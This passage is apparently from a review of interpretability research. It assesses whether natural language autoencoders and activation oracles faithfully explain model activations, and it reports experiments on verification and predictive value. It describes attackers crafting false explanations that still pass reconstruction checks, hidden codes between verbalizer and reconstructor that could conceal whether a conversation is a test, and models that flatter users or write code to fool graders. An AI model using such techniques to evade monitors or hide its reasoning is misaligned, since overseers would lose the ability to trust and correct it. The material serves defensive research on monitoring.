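Unlike a heatmap, an NLA has a built-in way to check its output. If someone has manipulated an explanation, reconstructing the activation from the false text should produce a large error that reveals the manipulation. In a small independent test on Qwen, an experimenter could reverse explanations while the model's answer stayed the same in 99.6% of cases.

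Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a version of the check on explanations that nobody had attacked. They deleted one claim at a time from the Opus 4.6 NLA's texts and measured the change in reconstruction error. Removing true claims raised the error more than removing false ones. But removing false claims that fit the subject raised it more than removing unrelated false claims, and an attacker would presumably choose false claims that fit. Both trends were noisy, and they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

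*Train the Model, Not the Reader* changed each of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA's explanations to a false alternative instead of deleting it. It counted a claim as grounded if the change lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at the most lenient threshold and 1.6% at the strictest.

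Those percentages are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the experimenters knew that the activation encoded a certain topic, a similar procedure detected the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing the middle figure of 2.1% by 0.28 gives about 7.5%. This correction is crude because the control worked somewhat differently, but it suggests that most specific claims would still be ungrounded.

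A better reconstructor might not fix this. Probes trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. If the activation never held a person's name, no reconstructor can detect that one name has been swapped for another. Detecting the swap requires the original text, and an inspector who has that text can check the name without an NLA.

### True accounts against close rivals

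*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the most direct test so far, which used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real chatbot conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned the NLA's explanation and eight competing texts into activations. The explanation won a comparison if its reconstruction was closer to the real activation than the competing text's.

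The right explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Against copies of itself with one claim altered, it won only 60.2% (95% interval: 47% to 73%), which is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. Its win rate was similar when two or four claims were altered.

One copy of the explanation replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in its description of the user's question about compliance. Introducing one false claim in this way increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation, already about 22 degrees, by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

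Changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to its existing error of 22 degrees. Treating the two as the short sides of a right-angled triangle, as in the FVE example, gives a new error of √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees, an increase of 0.06 degrees. Extrapolating from edits of up to 16 tokens, the paper estimates that corrupting about 62 tokens would move the reconstruction by as much as its existing error.

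The 60.2% win rate is hard to interpret because the test assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true, and most claims by the released open-model NLAs are not supported by their source text. Suppose that only 20% of the altered claims had been true before they were changed. A perfect judge would win all of those comparisons but could only guess at the other 80%, where one falsehood had replaced another, so it would win 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% overall. The win rate alone therefore doesn't show that the reconstructor is unable to recognise a true claim.

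The angles are more informative. The test lets the reconstructor compare an explanation with an altered copy, but an inspector would have only one version. She would have to set a single threshold for all conversations, and the ordinary differences between them would hide an increase of 0.06 degrees on top of 22.

Replacing an explanation with that of a different conversation increased the error by almost 24 degrees, roughly doubling it. If the activation itself had not changed, this error would probably reveal that an attacker had replaced the account of a harmful request with a paragraph about cooking. It would probably not reveal a smaller edit, such as changing "the user wants to avoid detection" to "the user wants to avoid delay".

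The reconstructor does respond to small changes in meaning, however. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to be about a mouse. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. At a sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the difference between the reconstructions pointed in a meaningful direction. But because they chose the strength themselves, the experiment provides no evidence that the difference was big enough to notice in a score.

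### When the attacker knows about the check

None of those edits were designed to preserve the reconstruction score. An attacker who knew about the check would look for false text that also scores well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* simulated this attack on Pythia-160M, a small open model. A false claim normally lowers an explanation's reconstruction score. The simulated attacker kept the false claim and edited the rest of the text to raise the score, recovering about 87% of the loss. For example, if a false claim had lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.70, these edits would have raised it to about 0.79.

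The paper proposes using a fresh probe to check an explanation's claims about chosen facts directly against the activation. To make this possible, the developer adds small linear classifiers during training that keep those facts readable in the target model's activations. After the attacker's edits, the probe could still distinguish true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51, about chance level, on a model without the extra training. The extra training worsened the model's predictions slightly, by about 0.01 nats.

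This defence is promising, but only the model's developer can apply it, and only to facts chosen in advance. Also, the simulated attacker could edit only the text, not the activation. A linear probe is the explainer from the linear example, so someone who could alter the activation might be able to mislead the probe too.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor may also share a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes lowered the FVE much. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a rewrite by another model typically moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to a different conversation's explanation. But about 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest.

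These tests can detect a code that depends on particular words, but a code can also use the claims themselves. In the earlier example of the harbour at dusk, both "a port at nightfall" and the French translation would still signal a test. The Qwen NLA that started from false statements might pass all of these tests.

A separately trained reconstructor is better able to detect this kind of code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trained small NLAs on stories generated from a template, so the experimenters knew every fact. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In one case, the verbalizer confidently stated a fact that the target model had not yet reached, and the reconstructor relied on the wording anyway. With an independent reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence.

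The experimenters who varied Claude's guesses could run a similar check on a real model, though they do not report trying it. They have a verbalizer trained on false statements and a reconstructor trained on normal guesses. If the false text scored badly with that reconstructor, auditors would have a practical way to detect an NLA with a corrupted start.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the reconstructor can flag a false explanation that the verbalizer writes after an attacker changes an activation or a prompt. The experiments above all edited the text or the NLA's training. When the activation has changed, the reconstructor compares the false text with the altered activation, and the two may match well. A proper test would set an error threshold using ordinary inputs, count how many manipulated explanations exceed it, and then repeat the attack with the attacker also trying to keep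 the reconstruction error low.

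## Testing whether a stable explanation is also faithful

A method that ignores its input would pass every robustness test. For example, an explainer that responds to every activation with "the model is being honest" would pass, but it would be wrong whenever the model was lying. Evaluators therefore need to test whether a robust explanation is also true. They can check its claims against the input, edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, or test whether the explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do.

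### Why robust explanations might tend to be faithful

Lee and colleagues argue that robustness and faithfulness usually go together. Without robustness, an auditor may get several conflicting accounts of the same behaviour and have no way to choose between them. She has more reason to think an account reflects the network and not noise if it stays the same across repeated runs and changes to the input. Lee and colleagues add that if robust explanations are generally faithful, themes shared by several such explanations should reveal something about the behaviour.

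If a network handles two loan applications by the same computation, and the explainer reports "income decided this" for one and "income played no part" for the other, at least one report must be false. Matching reports are not necessarily true, however. Reports can also differ without conflicting, since "a question about medicine" and "a sentence that is about to end" can both be true of one activation.

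Lee and colleagues give an example of a subtler problem. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor", and one neuron drives the choice of "el". In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might therefore detect either doctors or men, and only the first would suggest bias. Both explanations are equally stable, and only text that breaks the pattern can distinguish them. Lee and colleagues therefore treat reproducibility as necessary but not sufficient. They also require explanations to make claims that predict new behaviour and that an experiment could disprove. The explainer with one sentence fails these extra requirements, so it is a counterexample to robustness alone, not to their full set of standards.

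Whether a robust explanation is more likely to be faithful depends on the kind of errors the explainer makes. Repeating the explanation can reveal random errors, because they rarely recur, but not systematic ones, which recur every time.

### Measures of faithfulness can disagree

Another difficulty in testing faithfulness separately is that researchers measure it in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

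Their example has an input with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. An explanation gives each feature an importance, and the measures judge it as follows:

- Infidelity is the average squared gap between each feature's stated importance and the actual drop in score when that feature is removed. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the two top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
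- Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when those two features are removed and the others remain. Higher is better.

| Explanation | Stated importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. Explanation A gives the exact effect of each individual feature, but it comes last on the other two measures because the features interact. Features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, while features 3 and 4 alone produce 6.

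The proof shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do, and it covers scores and highlighted features but not written explanations. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement without a statement of what the explanation is supposed to mean. A highlighted feature might mean "the prediction depends on this" or "this is enough for the prediction", and the choice between them has to be based on how the explanation will be used. For example, US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants improve or correct their applications. Both purposes affect what an accurate reason has to include.

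This also weakens the inference from robustness to faithfulness. Three perfectly robust explainers could produce A, B and C, so we can't use stability to tell which is best. An explainer that always named features 3 and 4 would even get the best comprehensiveness score here, despite ignoring both the network and the input. It would presumably do badly on other inputs, so an evaluator should test many inputs and compare every score with that of a constant answer.

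Written explanations are similarly ambiguous, and each possible meaning needs a separate test. If an NLA's explanation includes the word "Russian", it might mean that the prompt mentions Russian, that the model represents the user as Russian, or that this representation caused the model to reply in Russian.

### Checking claims against the input

Claims about the prompt are the easiest to test because the evaluator can read the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the claims that the Opus 4.6 NLA made about passages of ordinary text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA might describe the theme ("Joseon dynasty historical records"), name an entity (a historical figure called Jungjong) or give a detail, such as a supposed quotation.

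At the rates given earlier (64% of claims about themes were right, 28% about named entities and 24% about details), an explanation with two claims of each kind would have on average about 2.3 true claims out of six. False claims are hard to spot for someone who has not read the input, because they tend to fit the theme. For example, one false claim in the NLA's explanation was that the Korean passage cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a plausible source that the passage did not mention. The rates are approximate because the judge sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

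Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLA explanations with features from a sparse autoencoder and generally found strong agreement. But those features represent broad concepts, so the comparison cannot confirm the specific details in an explanation, which are where the NLA is least reliable.

None of this directly tests claims about what the model is thinking. An NLA that invents quotations may well invent thoughts too, but the prompt can't be used to check claims about thoughts. To test claims that the model knew it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect that belief. They used the rule described earlier, under which one of 50 explanations is enough to flag a transcript.

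The method flagged transcripts where it should have. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of programmers using Claude, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic never raised the share of transcripts flagged, although several of the reductions were small enough to be chance. Adding a vector that represented being tested raised the share in all six evaluations where this was tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.

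An explainer that always returned the same sentence would fail these tests, so passing them is evidence that the NLA responds to something relevant. The tests are less conclusive about whether it is responding to the model's belief, because a verbalizer that infers more than the model did would also find a realistic prompt less like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make such inferences, but speculate that having only one activation makes this harder. Adding a vector to the activations shows that the NLA can read that vector, whether or not it represents a belief.

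The rates are also not probabilities. In the blackmail evaluation, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The NLA's explanations did not mention the suspicion even when they were taken right beside a sentence in which the model voiced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

### Editing an explanation and rebuilding the activation

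If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing that thing should change the model's behaviour. An NLA makes this convenient to test because its reconstructor can turn edited text into an activation. The earlier experiment used this method to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break had mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote any of the second line.

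The researchers edited that explanation and took *Δ*, the difference between the two reconstructions. They then replaced the model's activation *h* at the line break with

*h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖

where *α* sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's own length. At an *α* of 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", though the researchers counted only about half of the attempts as successful. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

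An *α* of 0.5 is a strong push, turning the activation by about 27 degrees if *Δ* is at right angles to it. A stricter test replaces the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. One likely reason for the failure on Opus 4.6 is that subtraction cancels errors that the two reconstructions share, while direct replacement puts them into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that Opus 4.6 may keep its plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens.

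A second experiment makes it less plausible that the successful runs worked just because the added vector made the word "mouse" more likely. The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers became more common than they did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Nothing in the edit named an odd number, so the vector must have changed something earlier in the model's choice. However, the original behaviour varied with the size of the reward, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

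Both experiments test the reconstructor more than the explanation. If a verbalizer wrote "the next line will end in rabbit" for every activation, editing that sentence to say "mouse" could still give much the same *Δ*, and adding *Δ* could change the rhyme just as often. The experiment shows that the model can use a rhyme plan at the line break, which makes it more likely that the plan was there. Showing that the NLA detected the plan would also require cases where the model had a different plan and the explanation changed accordingly. A random vector is a weak control for the same reason. A better control would be to edit an explanation known to be false and see whether the resulting vector works less well.

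### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A useful explanation should also help someone predict behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier for its transcript-only control, describes a large test of this using a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

CHIVE collects prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each from the model under study. An AI agent looks for surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the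 misleading names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the agent chose to test. After filtering out vague or confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B.

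The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true and could query its tool, if it had one, up to five times. None of the three tools (an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle) helped. Across different settings for Gemma, they changed the predictor's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise how the predictor used each tool overnight, but the tools still didn't help.

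An explainer that always returned the same sentence would also add nothing, so this test could not distinguish the three tools from it. Unlike such an explainer, however, the tools did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better. In the randomNum case, the NLA's output "likely generating a random integer between min and max" helped the predictor. In other cases the output missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

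The NLA explanations also seldom stated the causal claims the predictor needed. They nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. An explanation can therefore be faithful about what an activation contains and still be useless for predicting the effect of an edit. For example, stating that the code generates random numbers adds nothing for a predictor that already has the transcript.

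These results seem to conflict with earlier audits, in which the same kinds of tool helped investigators find behaviours that developers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think the training explains the difference. A model with an implanted secret often has a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can look for that mismatch. The ordinary behaviours in CHIVE depend on something already in the prompt, so there is no such mismatch to find.

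Anthropic's audits use NLAs in a third way, to suggest explanations that investigators can check. Karvonen and colleagues doubt how much this adds. They described the behaviour in each of four published NLA case studies to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. The models' first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause at least 60% of the time. In the case where Opus 4.6 misreported a calculator answer, the first guess matched the NLA's suggestion in all 20 attempts.

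The guesses were less reliable for the Russian replies, where Claude Opus 4.5 put the right cause first in only 3 of 10 attempts. Whoever wrote the descriptions also knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. A list of guesses does not show which one is right. An NLA could still be valuable if it helped an investigator choose, but CHIVE tested something close to this and found no benefit.

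The test may make the tools look worse than they are. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. In a shorter account of the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes. Audits look at things like a model writing code to fool a grader, which activations may represent more clearly. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, but findings about beliefs tend to imply a prediction. "The model thought it had permission" is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without permission. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

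### What activation oracles can answer

An activation oracle lets an investigator ask about a specific property directly, rather than rely on an NLA to mention it. The oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the one under study, trained to answer questions about activations. The investigator adds the activations to the oracle's residual stream at marked places in its prompt, then asks the question in ordinary language.

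Anthropic describes three kinds of training data. The first consists of questions about a model given a system prompt to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate, and the oracle must identify that behaviour from the activations. The second consists of yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a text is positive. In the third, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activation, which needs no human labels and so can use any amount of text.

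*Activation Oracles*, by the method's developers, tests it on four tasks that involve finding out what a model learned during fine-tuning. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the tasks. On the fourth, they matched or beat the other methods that read the model's internals, but did worse than prompting the model in ways that could make it reveal its secret.

The taboo task is the most persuasive example. The developers took activations from the start of the model's reply and asked the oracle "What is the secret word?" The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not have copied it from the text. The oracle had also trained only on activations from the original model, before that model learned a secret. Across four models, more varied training data improved performance on the simpler tests, which suggests that larger training sets would help further.

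Anthropic also warns that an oracle may make inferences that the model has not made. Suppose a model represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that he is Irish. An oracle that reads the same facts could infer this itself and report it to an auditor as the model's conclusion.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that this happens in practice. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles answered mostly from their own knowledge. A second problem, which the paper calls text inversion, is that an oracle can decode nearby words from the activation and paraphrase them, because much of its training consists of predicting those words. Such an answer can be correct but adds little to what the investigator could have read in the transcript.

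The experimenters designed three tasks where paraphrasing would not help, and the released Qwen3 oracles did no better, or barely better, than chance on all of them:

- Asked for the answer to a sum before the model had written any of it, the oracle gave the same handful of numbers whatever the sum was.
- Some models had changed an answer to please the user and justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning.
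- When a logic puzzle lacked a key fact, the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about.

The oracle's answers to the sums are close to a real example of an explainer that always gives the same sentence. Almost no attack on the activation will change answers that hardly depend on it. But a failure on these tasks is evidence against the oracle only if the activation contains the answer, and a small model may not have worked out a sum before it starts writing.

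Oracles did better at explaining why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but when the experimenters edited the text, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords. Oracles also did well at detecting when someone had slightly altered an activation, before the change affected the text. The paper describes the weaknesses as fixable and recommends that every future test include a run in which the oracle receives no activations.

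Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute part of this. They found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 when the model is flattering the user and 0.1 when it is not. It answers "no" both times and scores 50%, but the probabilities separate the cases perfectly. On a test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83, so its probabilities evidently contained information that its answers did not. An investigator who asks one question and reads the answer would still get "no", so she needs labelled examples to decide what probability counts as a "yes".

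They also found that oracles need more than one activation. On questions about why a model was about to backtrack, the average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation to 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored lower than that when it answered the same questions from the full text. An oracle that relied on text inversion alone probably would not beat a model that has the text, unless its training had made it better at such questions.

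Their work also provides some of the best evidence that stable answers tend to be true. On the taboo task, the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled 10 answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right. But only 19.4% of cases passed, so the rule discarded about three in five of the correct answers. The rule worked because the oracle's mistakes varied between samples. It would help much less with the sums, where the oracle kept giving the same few numbers.

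An explanation can be stable over repeated samples but unstable in other respects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained oracles from NLAs, found that rewording the question shifted scores by 10% in either direction, although neither the model nor its activations had changed. When asked about a reply on electronic locks, one of their oracles invented a story about memorable brand names. They find an oracle's inventions harder to spot than an NLA's because the question suggests what a plausible answer would be.

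Better training helps somewhat. Bauer and colleagues wrote new questions about what a model would reason next, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the preceding text. This and other changes raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They report that the new oracles are less vague and hallucinate less, but they call the gain in ability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

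### Whether the plain meaning carries the information

A faithful and robust explanation is of little use if people can't understand it. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some NLAs' text became garbled while their FVE rose. The warm start prevented this, but writing quality still declined steadily during training.

Paraphrasing, reordering and translating the explanations lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow as training continued. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact words or their order.

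Rewriting the explanation to remove contradictory claims and make it coherent also lowered the FVE substantially, as did summarizing it in two or three sentences. The drop may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not count this as clear evidence of a code, since both changes remove information. That seems right for the summary, but the drop from removing contradictions is more troubling. If an explanation describes a passage as both a legal contract and a children's story, a reader will discard one description or distrust both, while the reconstructor can use the combination. The contradiction might also reflect the model's uncertainty, but an explicit statement of that uncertainty would be more transparent.

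A more direct test is to measure what a reader learns from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something like this in five evaluations, in which a grader used an NLA's explanations to recover a fact the researchers already knew, such as a user's occupation. All three NLAs they tested improved during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86% on one evaluation. The scores show that some of the information is in the plain meaning of the explanations, because the grader had not trained alongside the verbalizer. However, the researchers note that a language model given the original prompt would probably have done well on all five evaluations, so the scores don't show that the explanations reveal anything new.

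The same design could detect a code that survives paraphrase, like the harbour scenes that marked whether a conversation was a test. An evaluator would give readers only the explanations and ask which conversations were tests. Readers who took "a harbour at noon" literally would do no better than chance, even if the reconstructor rebuilt every activation almost perfectly.
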